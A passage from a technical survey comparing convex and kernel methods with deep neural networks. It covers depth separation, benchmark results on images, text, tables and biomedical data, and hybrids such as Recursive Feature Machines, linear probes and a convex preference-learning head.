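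The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial g of fixed degree, and training one layer at a time. The most restrictive condition is that M reveal all the hidden directions at once. This excludes some targets where the network can detect certain directions only after learning others. The condition also makes the choice of loss important, because the loss determines the ℓᵢ. In a small experiment with two hidden directions and four hidden units, Zhang and colleagues fitted the required number of examples as a power of d, and the exponent fell towards 1 as d grew.

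### A function that needs depth

All the targets so far have a compact two-layer network. Some functions do not, and a sawtooth construction due to Matus Telgarsky is the simplest case. On the interval from 0 to 1, the tent function

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, using two ReLU units. Applying it to its own output gives two teeth, and applying it k times gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth, made of 2ᵏ straight pieces. A network with k hidden layers of two units each computes this function.

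A two-layer network with m ReLU units has at most m + 1 straight pieces on a line, since each unit adds at most one bend. It therefore needs 2ᵏ − 1 units to match the sawtooth's 2ᵏ pieces. For k = 20, that is 1,048,575 units, compared with 40 in the deep network. A much smaller two-layer network cannot approximate the sawtooth closely either. The sawtooth crosses the height ½ once on each piece, but a function with far fewer pieces stays on one side of that height over most of the teeth, so its average error is at least a fixed constant.

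This limit also applies to the Pilanci–Ergen reformulation, because its solution is a two-layer network. An optimal network for n examples needs at most n + 1 units, so one for 1,000 examples needs at most 1,002 straight pieces.

But training may not find a small deep network even if one exists. In 2020, Daniely and Malach listed as an open direction the search for targets that gradient descent can learn with three layers but not with two.

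### When kernels keep up

In some experiments, kernels come close to neural networks on image data. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reconciles these experiments with the results above by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions.

In their model, the target depends only on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary more along those directions, with a variance r² times that of the others. The degree rule then holds with d replaced by an effective dimension,

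d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

If r is 1, the effective dimension is still d. If r² is at least d/d₀, the effective dimension is d₀, and the kernel does as well as it would using only the directions that matter.

One of their simulations has 1,024 dimensions, of which 16 matter, and a target of degree 4. If all dimensions have equal variance, the rule requires about 1,024⁴, or 10¹², examples. If the relevant dimensions have 64 times as much variance as the rest, the effective dimension is 16 and the rule requires about 16⁴, or 65,536. The error of kernel ridge regression followed the effective dimension, as predicted. The network's error was lower and depended less on the variances, but it also rose as the variances became more equal, which the theory does not explain.

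Natural images plausibly meet the condition for a small effective dimension. Most of their variation is in coarse patterns of light and dark (the low frequencies), and the object's class also depends mostly on these patterns. The researchers tested this explanation by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images in Fashion-MNIST, which makes the inputs vary more equally in all directions. A two-layer network, the matching kernels and even a quadratic model had similar accuracy on the original images, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network as the noise increased.

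They also did the opposite, replacing the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that a model had to rely on fine detail. The kernels again fell behind on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where they compared a small convolutional network with its own NTK. Because these experiments change the data and keep the methods the same, they are better evidence for the explanation than a comparison across datasets. The model of the data is still a simplification, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that a non-linear structure would describe real images better than a fixed set of directions.

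Anyone who knows the relevant directions can create this favourable case by stretching the inputs along them before applying the kernel. The hybrid methods in a later section estimate these directions from a fitted kernel model.

### Convex methods outside the bounds

The dimension bound assumes that the result lies in a subspace that does not depend on the labels. According to Kamath and colleagues, this covers linear models trained without a penalty and all those whose objective depends only on the training loss and the Euclidean length of the weights. These include kernel ridge regression, kernel SVMs and kernel logistic regression. The lasso is excluded because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and the representer theorem does not hold for that penalty.

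The lasso can learn the parities of 5 bits out of 30 from a few dozen examples. It uses all 142,506 parities as features and minimises ½‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖₁. Suppose the correct parity has weight 1 − λ/n, with λ < n, and all the others have weight zero. The residual is then λ/n times the labels, so its inner product with the correct feature is λ, as a nonzero weight requires. Every other feature has a smaller inner product in absolute value, unless it matches the labels, or their exact opposites, on every training example. If none does, which happens more than 99% of the time with 25 random examples, this is the only solution. Setting λ = 0.3n gives the correct parity a weight of 0.7 and a mean squared error of 0.09. Every kernel method needs at least 128,256 examples to reach an error of 0.1.

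Ridge regression on the same features and the same 25 examples is a kernel method. Its average error over the targets is at least 99.98% of the error of predicting zero. The two problems differ only in the penalty. Both are convex, have a single optimum and use features chosen in advance.

The lasso needs a lot of computation to achieve this. Kamath and colleagues observe that learning with one feature per candidate is not much different from searching the candidates directly, and that no kernel trick avoids writing the features out. For parities of 10 bits out of 100, the lasso would need 17 trillion features. Convex reformulations of neural networks have the same problem, because they also use a penalty like the lasso's to select from a huge list of candidates.

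A target can be much easier to learn when the data indicate which inputs matter. On Daniely and Malach's distribution, only the relevant bits correlate with the label, so a lasso on the raw bits selects exactly those bits, given enough examples and a suitable penalty. Kernel ridge regression on the selected bits is then easy because, with k = 5, only 32 different inputs remain. Each step is a convex problem with a single optimum, and together they learn a target that no fixed feature map of reasonable size can learn.

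## Measured accuracy gaps on images, text, tables and scientific data

On real data such as photographs, hospital records, gene measurements and text, the accuracy gap between convex models and deep networks varies widely. It is zero in some gene experiments and, at the other extreme, as large as the gap between a table of word counts and a current language model. The lower bounds above don't estimate this gap, because they concern targets that researchers constructed to be hard for kernels. A comparison is fair if both models have the same training data and comparable tuning, and many published comparisons fail one of these conditions.

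### Images

Researchers have measured the gap most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks, spreading the kernel matrix over many machines and solving the linear system iteratively. They also used data augmentation, a standard practice for neural networks, to enlarge the training set twentyfold with copies of each photograph that were flipped, cropped, or changed in colour or contrast. Their best kernel classified 91.2% of the test photographs correctly, then the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method. The table gives the best results they list for each type of architecture with augmented CIFAR-10 data.

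| Architecture | Kernel | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The network is four to five points more accurate than the kernel in every row, and in the last row its error rate is less than half the kernel's. Accuracy rises by about 27 points in both columns from the first row to the last. On this dataset, the architecture, which a designer fixes before training, affects accuracy far more than whether the features change during training.

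This is about as fair as such comparisons get, though each method had an advantage. Adlam and colleagues helped their best kernel by tuning its architecture separately, so it doesn't quite match the network's. The network probably benefited from more varied training data, because networks usually get new random alterations in every pass, whereas the kernel had twenty fixed versions of each photograph. The gap was twice as wide on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs made to resemble the original test set, where the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

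Without augmentation, kernels compare better with networks. Lee and colleagues found that the fully connected kernel beat the corresponding network even when the network was trained with a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping. For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel beat a plainly trained network, but combining weight decay with early stopping improved the network by 10 to 15 points, enough to beat the kernel. With pooling, even the plainly trained network beat the kernel, although removing correlations between pixels beforehand brought the kernel within one or two points.

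They also compared the NTK with the simpler neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide random network. The NNGP kernel was usually more accurate than the NTK on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, and it took about half the computation. So in the infinite-width limit, where training no longer changes the features, training the hidden layers too does not reliably help.

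Adlam and colleagues tested whether kernels keep improving as the data grow. They used up to five million training examples from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The kernels' error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for the more elaborate kernels. With 1.6 million synthetic training images, the pooling kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on held-out synthetic images and 89.1% on the real CIFAR-10 test set. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.4% and 89.0%. Their table gives no training-set size for the ResNet, so these similar accuracies don't establish that the two learn equally well from the same data.

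The amount of computation is the more serious obstacle. On CIFAR-10, computing a Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute on one GPU and gives an error of about 40%. The pooling kernel takes around 300 GPU hours and cuts the error to about 10%. For five million images, the kernel matrix filled about 100 terabytes. The work per pair of images grows with the square of the number of pixels, so a pair at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 takes 2,401 times as much computation as a pair at CIFAR's 32 by 32. Adlam and colleagues went as far as Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Without augmentation, their kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, against 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer network. These results are roughly tied, but people seldom train image networks without augmentation.

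Networks have meanwhile improved by using other data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported in 2020 that a transformer pre-trained on some 300 million other images classified 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, making about one-seventeenth as many errors as the best kernel. This is not a fair comparison of training methods, since the kernel saw only CIFAR-10. It is still informative, because pre-training transfers learned features from one dataset to another, and a kernel whose features were fixed in advance has no learned features to transfer.

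### Text

Simple convex models can be very good at sorting documents by topic. *TabOmics* (2026) presents a pre-trained network for tables with many columns, and its tumour-data benchmark also includes two old tasks built from word counts in newsgroup messages. The scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which give the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty (lasso plus ridge, so the optimum is unique) scored 0.997 at separating baseball from hockey, and the best of the other models listed scored 0.999. On messages about PCs and Macs, where the vocabularies overlap more, logistic regression scored 0.955 and the best other model scored 0.981.

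No convex or kernel model trained from raw text comes close to current language models at predicting the next word. The obvious convex candidate is logistic regression with one feature for each possible sequence of preceding words. Without a penalty, its optimum is a table of how often each word followed each sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four words, far more than any collection of text contains, so the table has no counts for most of them. The largest such table described so far, the infini-gram model of Liu and colleagues (2024), covers 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it looks up the longest passage immediately before it that also occurs somewhere in those 5 trillion, and it is correct 47% of the time on human-written text. It is useful as a supplement to a neural language model, as Liu and colleagues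 propose, but the lookup cannot help with a passage in which one decisive word is new.

If every sequence has its own feature, the kernel gives two sequences a similarity of 1 when they are identical and 0 otherwise. "The vet examined the cat" is then as far from "the vet examined the dog" as from a line of a tax form, so nothing the model learns about the sentence with the cat carries over to the one with the dog. A neural language model learns a vector for each word. Words that can replace each other end up with similar vectors because this lowers the loss, and later layers do something comparable for phrases and passages.

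With all earlier layers frozen, training the output layer of a neural language model is already a convex problem, because that layer is a logistic regression over the vocabulary. A convex alternative therefore lacks the representation that feeds the last layer, not a better loss or solver. Nobody knows how to write by hand a similarity function between passages that could replace that representation. Computing power is a further barrier, since a kernel matrix over a trillion tokens would have 10²⁴ entries.

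Classical encodings of text, however, sometimes give better predictions than learned ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of prediction from tables, some with text columns. It compared vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large pre-trained language model, with TF-IDF, a classical encoding that counts terms and gives common ones less weight. The learned vectors did better on short texts, while TF-IDF generally did better on long ones. This is a weak test of learned representations because the benchmark kept only the first 32 of each vector's 4,096 numbers.

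### Tables

Linear models do not do well on average on tables of customers or patients, even though each column already means something. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, keeping only those that represented real prediction tasks and met its other criteria. BeyondArena extends the work to 142 datasets, including very small and very large ones, and tasks where the test data come from a later period or from new groups, such as another hospital.

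Both benchmarks rank models by Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated model does better on a given dataset. Ratings are comparable only within a column, because each benchmark has its own reference model set at 1,000. Every model in the table is tuned and averaged over several settings.

| Model | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 889 |
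| Random forest | 1201 | 962 |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1292 | not tested |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 1208 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 1188 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 1283 |

RealMLP's lead over the linear model implies that it wins on about 98% of TabArena's datasets and 91% of BeyondArena's. One likely reason for the difference is that BeyondArena has 52 datasets with at most a thousand training rows, while TabArena excluded datasets with fewer than 500. Linear models came first on about six of BeyondArena's 142 datasets, counting ties as fractions. On TabArena, the best model's error was on average 31% lower than the linear model's and 14% lower than the additive model's.

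The explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. It builds its curves by boosting small decision trees, so it isn't strictly a single-optimum model, and neither benchmark tested the convex version with splines. Still, the boosting machine's rating suggests that much of the linear model's deficit comes from fitting straight lines, which a convex model can replace with curves. The rest presumably comes from interactions among inputs. Boosted trees find these by choosing thresholds one after another, with no guarantee of a global optimum, and they rival the neural networks, so the gap on tables is between linear models and flexible ones, whether deep or not.

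Small differences at the top of these rankings warrant caution because the researchers behind both benchmarks include makers of RealMLP and of several pre-trained tabular networks. The linear model's place near the bottom doesn't depend on those models, since boosted trees from other groups are also far ahead of it. A stronger objection is that Erickson and colleagues ran every model without adding features of their own, and they acknowledge that adding them could change the ranking. A linear model has the most to gain from added features such as ratios or logarithms.

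Tuning and training RealMLP took a median of 6,565 seconds per thousand rows in TabArena, compared with 47 for the linear model. RealMLP's accuracy also depended on averaging models trained with different settings. A single tuned RealMLP was rated 1349, below a single tuned CatBoost at 1475.

### Clinical prediction

Medicine is the field where logistic regression has the best record. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors per study. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. For a typical model with an AUROC of 0.75, the uncertainty was about 0.03 either way. In the 137 comparisons at high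 risk of bias, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage at the time may therefore have come from faulty validation.

That review predates the current methods for tables. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, from electronic health records to measurements of proteins and genes. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0. It is a pre-trained network that takes the whole training table as input and predicts without further training. CatBoost had an average rank of 9.1, xRFM (a kernel method that learns its features) 9.6, an ordinary neural network 10.6, a support vector machine 10.8 and the elastic net 10.9. An untuned linear model had 15.2, so a comparison that uses one as the baseline will overstate the advantage of the proposed method.

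The newer models have a real but modest advantage in these ranks. On 41 of the 94 datasets, at least one of the five best models was a linear model, a support vector machine or another classical baseline. The ten leading models did not differ significantly from one another. The team behind the benchmark includes the makers of one of the ranked networks, which came seventh.

Noise helps to explain why better methods gain so little in medicine. If patients' true risks of some outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 40%, even a model that predicts every patient's risk exactly has an AUROC of only 0.71, because many patients at high risk stay well and some at low risk fall ill. If a logistic regression scores 0.69 on such data, feature learning from the same measurements could add at most 0.02.

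### Proteins, molecules and gene perturbations

Kernels derived from neural networks have done well on scientific data for which no neural network architecture is established. Adlam and colleagues used them to predict how mutations in the shell of a virus used for gene therapy affect its function, with datasets of 82,000 to 284,000 examples. They tested six ways of dividing the data. The rank correlation between the kernel's predictions and the measurements was higher than the best result from an earlier benchmark on three, with the largest gap 0.64 against 0.48, and lower by 0.03 to 0.05 on the other three. Trained on 350,000 molecules tested for biological activity, the kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two plain graph networks and 0.301 for the best network without extra data. Adlam and colleagues chose the kernels' settings using only 2,000 to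 2,500 training examples, so there may be room for improvement.

Gene perturbation is the most contested case. In these experiments, biologists switch a gene off or turn its activity up, then measure the activity of all the other genes. A model must predict the outcome for a gene, or a pair of genes, that nobody has yet perturbed. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) found that none of seven deep models, five of them foundation models pre-trained on single-cell data, beat deliberately simple baselines.

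*PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* writes out the linear baseline. Let X hold the average activity of each gene (rows) after each perturbation (columns). The model is

X ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where each row of G describes a gene in a few numbers, each row of P describes a perturbation, and b is an offset. Only W has to be fitted, by least squares, so with a ridge penalty the model has a single optimum. To predict a new perturbation, one adds its description to P.

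Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *Systema* used baselines that require no fitting. They predict the effect of perturbing one gene as the average over all perturbed cells, and the effect of perturbing two genes as the average of the two single-gene profiles. On ten datasets, these averages performed about as well as three established deep models.

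Earlier claims for deep learning rested on comparisons with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced one of those three models. For single-gene perturbations, it compared GEARS with another deep model, a baseline that assumes no change, and one that spreads effects along an inferred gene network, but not with an average over perturbed cells. The number of cells in the paper's two datasets also overstates how much data is available for predicting the effect of a new gene. Each dataset has more than 170,000 cells, but the relevant sample size is the number of perturbations, which is 1,543 in one and 1,092 in the other.

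The replies have concentrated on how to score the predictions. If 90% of the squared change in gene activity is common to all perturbations, the average over perturbed cells captures that 90% without any information about the particular gene perturbed. A score that rewards this will rank the average highly even if a deep model is better at predicting the remaining 10%, which is often what a biologist wants to know. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that several later benchmarks found measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Failing to beat an average is a poor result for the deep models, but it doesn't prove that gene effects are linear, since it may only mean that no method yet predicts much of what is specific to each gene.

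### Sample size, noise and known features

When least squares fits p weights to n examples with noise variance s², errors in the estimated weights add about s²p/n to the squared error of its predictions. For 20 clinical predictors and 1,250 patients, that is 1.6% of the noise variance. Adding all 190 products of two different predictors raises it to 16.8%, so the products improve predictions only if they explain additional variation in the outcome equal to more than 15% of the noise variance. With 100,000 patients, this threshold falls to 0.2%. Penalties on the weights reduce the added error, but any flexible model faces the same trade-off, which favours simpler models when examples are few or outcomes are noisy.

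Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that, across their 94 datasets, classical baselines were more competitive when there were more features per example (a rank correlation of 0.44), and neural networks did better with more examples (0.37). Both correlations are moderate, so dataset size alone is a poor guide to which model to use.

On images and text, kernels trained on millions of examples still trail deep networks, so sample size cannot explain the gap. The inputs are pixels and words, whose meaning depends on their neighbours, so useful features have to be designed or learned. Convolutional kernels get a large part of these features from their architecture. In PerturbNet's linear baselines for drugs and protein variants, P comes from pre-trained neural networks, so even a "simple linear baseline" can rest on learned features. By contrast, medical research has already identified blood pressure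 and tumour markers as useful features.

None of this reliably predicts which model will do best on a particular dataset. *TabOmics* includes several tasks that combine different kinds of molecular measurement from tumours. On ovarian cancer, elastic-net logistic regression scored 0.976, ahead of boosted trees, random forests and two pre-trained networks. On sarcoma, it scored 0.881 and came last among the same kinds of model, four points behind the best.

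## Hybrids that learn features and keep a convex step

Convex models trail deep networks most clearly on images and text, where a model has to learn useful features. A hybrid finds features by a non-convex procedure and then fits the weights on them by convex optimisation. Recursive Feature Machines do this by refitting a kernel method several times and changing the kernel between fits. Convex heads use features from a pretrained network and leave that network unchanged. In both designs, the convex step finds the best weights only for the features it is given.

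### Recursive Feature Machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) in *Science* in 2024. An RFM is kernel ridge regression with an adjustable kernel. It applies the kernel to M^½x and M^½x′ instead of x and x′, where M is a square matrix with one row for each input variable.

Training starts with M equal to the identity matrix, which leaves the inputs as they are, and solves the usual linear system (K + λI)α = y. The fitted function f then determines the next M through its average gradient outer product,

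AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the prediction changes with each input variable at example i. The algorithm puts this matrix, or a power of it, in place of M, fits the kernel regression again, and repeats.

Each diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes with one variable. The off-diagonal entries show which variables act in combination. If the fitted function is f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², its gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) in the first two positions and zero elsewhere, so the AGOP is a multiple of a matrix with ones in the top-left 2×2 block and zeros elsewhere. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2. With this matrix as M, the kernel depends only on x₁ + x₂, so the next fit is a regression on one variable instead of d. In practice, the first fit also varies slightly in irrelevant directions, so the update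 shrinks those directions without removing them.

In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the usual settings as at most ten rounds, with the AGOP raised to the power ¼ or ½. They keep the round with the lowest validation error.

Each fit has a unique solution for a given M and λ > 0, but no general theorem guarantees that the rounds lead to the best M. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) studies the natural objective for this task, which is to choose a matrix B and a function f together to minimise the ridge regression objective with the kernel k(Bx, Bx′). For a fixed B, this is ordinary kernel ridge regression. The objective is non-convex in B, by a symmetry argument like the one for hidden units. If the kernel depends only on the distance between its arguments, B and −B give the same kernel and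 therefore the same objective value. Their midpoint is B = 0, which maps every input to the same point, so the model can only predict a constant. If the objective were convex in B, no B could do better than this constant prediction.

Huang and colleagues prove that two gradient methods converge to a critical point of this objective, where the gradient is zero, though this need not be a global minimum. The first method solves the kernel regression exactly after every change to B, while the second takes only a few gradient steps on the coefficients. The first was less stable and less accurate in their experiments, so solving the convex part exactly at every step doesn't guarantee a better overall result. The RFM is close to the first method but uses the AGOP in place of a gradient step, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

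They also prove that the global minimiser learns multi-index models, which are targets that depend on a few hidden directions, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the input dimension. But no known algorithm is guaranteed to find that minimiser. Bach's convex networks have the same gap between what the optimum achieves and what an efficient algorithm can reach.

The basic RFM is deterministic. It always starts from the identity matrix and every step follows a formula, so two analysts who use the same data, settings and validation set will get the same model, up to rounding error. Without a guarantee, though, nobody can say how far the model's M is from the best one.

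### Finding the directions before predicting well

The loop can help only if the gradients of an inaccurate first fit already point in useful directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved that they can in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (May 2026). In their theorem, each input is a vector of d random bits, each 1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in r hidden directions, plus noise. The kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs.

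When the sample size is between dᵖ and dᵖ⁺¹, the first fit can capture only the part of the target of degree at most p, by the degree rule from the section on fixed features. Zhu and colleagues show that the top r eigenvectors of the fit's AGOP still converge to the hidden directions as d grows, if this low-degree part varies along all of them.

One of their test targets depends on a single direction u. With t = u·x, it is

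t + (t⁴ − 6t² + 3)/√24.

The linear term and the quartic term each account for about half the variance. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions (d¹·⁵ examples), the first fit should in theory learn the linear term and miss the rest, leaving a squared error of about half the variance. But the gradient of the linear term is u everywhere, so the AGOP already identifies the direction. A fixed kernel would need on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to learn the quartic term, whereas once u is known, only a curve in one variable remains to be fitted.

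The theorem also requires the hidden directions to be spread over many input variables, so that no single variable dominates. Zhu and colleagues tested the method in 100 dimensions with the Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/L). In one case, each hidden direction involved only about four variables, which violates this requirement. As the sample grew, the angle between the true and estimated directions became small while the test error of the first fit was still large. Further rounds reduced both the angle and the error. They conclude the AGOP probably works under broader conditions than they can prove.

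They also prove that one update stretches the inputs along every hidden direction, relative to the other directions, by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η). Here κ measures how strongly the low-degree part varies along the weakest hidden direction, and η is a small constant added to the diagonal of the AGOP to keep the other directions from vanishing. Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels can compete with networks when the inputs vary more along the relevant directions than along the rest, as they do after this update. Zhu and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not proved, that the second fit needs fewer examples.

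The theorem does not guarantee any reduction in the number of examples needed to learn the hardest targets. The parity of five random bits has no component below degree 5, so a kernel fitted to fewer than about d⁵ examples learns nothing about it, and its gradients contain no usable signal. The AGOP is guaranteed to be informative only when there are enough examples for an ordinary kernel method to learn the parity.

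### Results on tables

xRFM adapts the method to tables. It searches over a wider family of kernels, and it can use only the diagonal of the AGOP, which rescales individual columns without mixing them. It also divides large datasets with a tree. At each branch, it fits a kernel model to a random subsample, takes the top eigenvector of the AGOP, and splits the data at the median along that direction. Branches stop when they contain at most 60,000 examples, and each one gets its own RFM. Training time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, and different parts of the data can have different features. In a synthetic test, the target depended on one set of three variables when x₀ was positive and on another set when it was not. xRFM split on x₀ and found the right variables on each side.

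Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables. The figures below are for its 100 regression datasets. The error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the target, averaged geometrically across datasets, so a model that always predicts the mean would score about 1.

| Method | Error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 0.311 | 4.7 |
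| TabPFN-v2 (pre-trained network) | 0.323 | 6.6 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 0.329 | 8.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.336 | 7.8 |
| Kernel ridge regression, fixed Laplace kernel | 0.373 | 12.3 |

xRFM's error is about 17% lower than the fixed kernel's, which is the most relevant comparison. This difference overstates the effect of the AGOP alone, because xRFM also uses the tree and a wider choice of kernels. TabPFN-v2 was at a disadvantage because the benchmark's code limited it to 10,000 training examples per dataset.

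xRFM came third overall on the 200 classification datasets. On a reduced version of TabArena, it was among the top three for regression and competitive for classification. A kernel method that learns its features can thus match boosted trees and neural networks on tabular data, which methods with a fixed kernel usually do not.

The convex step in xRFM sets only the coefficients in each branch, which are globally optimal for that branch's M, kernel and penalty. The matrix M comes from the loop, the kernel and penalty come from a search over many settings, and the splits depend on random subsamples. Reproducing an xRFM model therefore requires a record of its random seeds, which the basic RFM does not need.

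### Wrong labels

RFMs perform poorly when training labels are wrong, at least on arithmetic tasks. In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) trained RFMs and small neural networks on tasks such as addition and multiplication modulo 61, using half of all pairs of numbers as training data. On clean data the two methods performed equally well. With noise in up to 32% of the training labels, the networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, but the RFMs' accuracy fell quickly and was 68 percentage points lower than the networks' at the highest noise level. Sampling the training pairs with replacement, which leaves fewer distinct pairs, also hurt RFMs much more than networks.

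To find the fault, Pasternak trained a network on data with 16% noise, used the outputs of its first layer as fixed features, and fitted a Laplace kernel regression to them. This model was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level, and more accurate than the network. Kernel regression can evidently tolerate many wrong labels if it has good features, so the fault is in the AGOP step, which is supposed to find those features.

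Pasternak's modified algorithm, K-Inverse-RFM, multiplies the labels by the inverse of the kernel matrix before each fit, averages the AGOP over several rounds, and uses a larger ridge penalty (λ = 0.01, compared with 0.00001 for the standard method). On average it closed 64% of the gap to the networks. Part of the gain may come from the larger penalty alone, because a penalty as small as 0.00001 lets a model fit wrong labels almost exactly. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest that each model reached on the test set during training. Both versions solve every kernel regression exactly, so failed optimisation does not explain their difference in accuracy.

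### Gated linear networks and deep kernel machines

Other designs build many layers out of steps that are convex or nearly so. In a gated linear network, which Veness and colleagues at DeepMind developed, every unit in every layer tries to predict the label itself. A unit receives the probabilities p₁, …, p_m that the units below assign to the positive class, and outputs

σ(Σᵢ wᵢ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

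Each unit performs logistic regression on the log-odds from the layer below, so its own loss is convex in its weights. The non-linearity comes from gating. Each unit has several weight vectors, and the position of the original input relative to a few fixed random hyperplanes determines which vector the unit uses.

Each unit trains without error signals from the layers above and cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum of its own loss. But the units below keep changing while those above them train, and no step minimises the final prediction's loss over all the weights together. The hyperplanes stay fixed, so the network learns weights for its regions but not their boundaries, and redrawing the hyperplanes gives a different model.

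Deep kernel machines (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) learn the similarities between training examples directly. Each layer has a matrix of similarities with one row per training example. The objective favours matrices that help predict the labels, and penalises each matrix for differing from the one a fixed kernel would compute from the layer below. If the penalty is very strong, the model becomes an ordinary fixed-kernel method.

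Once the last matrix is fixed, prediction is a kernel regression with a unique solution, but the objective is not generally convex over all the matrices jointly. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional version and later raised this to 94.5%, compared with 91.2% for the best fixed kernel of Adlam and colleagues. As with RFMs, much of the improvement over fixed kernels comes from a part of the training that is not guaranteed to have a single optimum.

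### Linear probes

The alternative is to learn features with ordinary deep learning and then fit a convex model to them. The simplest case is a linear probe. An analyst runs labelled examples through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear or logistic regression to them. With a ridge penalty, the probe has a single optimum for the given layer, examples and penalty strength λ.

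The penalty matters because activations have many dimensions. A layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token. With only a few hundred examples, a linear function can almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Unpenalised logistic regression then has no minimiser, and a perfect training score is not evidence that the network represents the concept. Analysts therefore judge probes on held-out examples.

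A linear probe's failures are easier to interpret when training finds the global optimum. If a small network trained on the activations fits the training labels poorly, the information may be missing or training may have failed. If a linear probe with a negligible penalty fits them poorly, no other linear function of the activations can do better on the probe's loss, though a non-linear function might.

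The fitted weights also define a direction in the space of activations. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares five ways of finding such a direction for a concept. They include scaled linear and logistic regression weights, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the top eigenvector of an RFM's AGOP. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the researchers choose the sign by its correlation with the labels. The regressions and the difference of averages each give a unique direction for given data and settings, but these directions are not all the same, so uniqueness doesn't establish that any of them is the one true direction for the concept.

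### COALA

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* presents COALA, a convex head for making language models produce responses that people prefer. It is trained on prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The usual baseline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO's objective is non-convex in the model's weights.

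COALA starts by freezing the language model and extracting its last-layer activations. It then trains a two-layer ReLU network on them to classify responses as preferred or rejected. This uses the convex reformulation with sampled activation patterns, and CRONOS as the solver. In the final phase, COALA freezes the hidden layer of this small network and retrains only the output weights θ. If h denotes the hidden layer's outputs and y = ±1 the label, the loss on one example is

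log(1 + exp(γ − βy θ·h)),

where β sets the scale and γ asks for a margin between preferred and rejected responses. This is logistic regression with an offset, so it is convex in θ.

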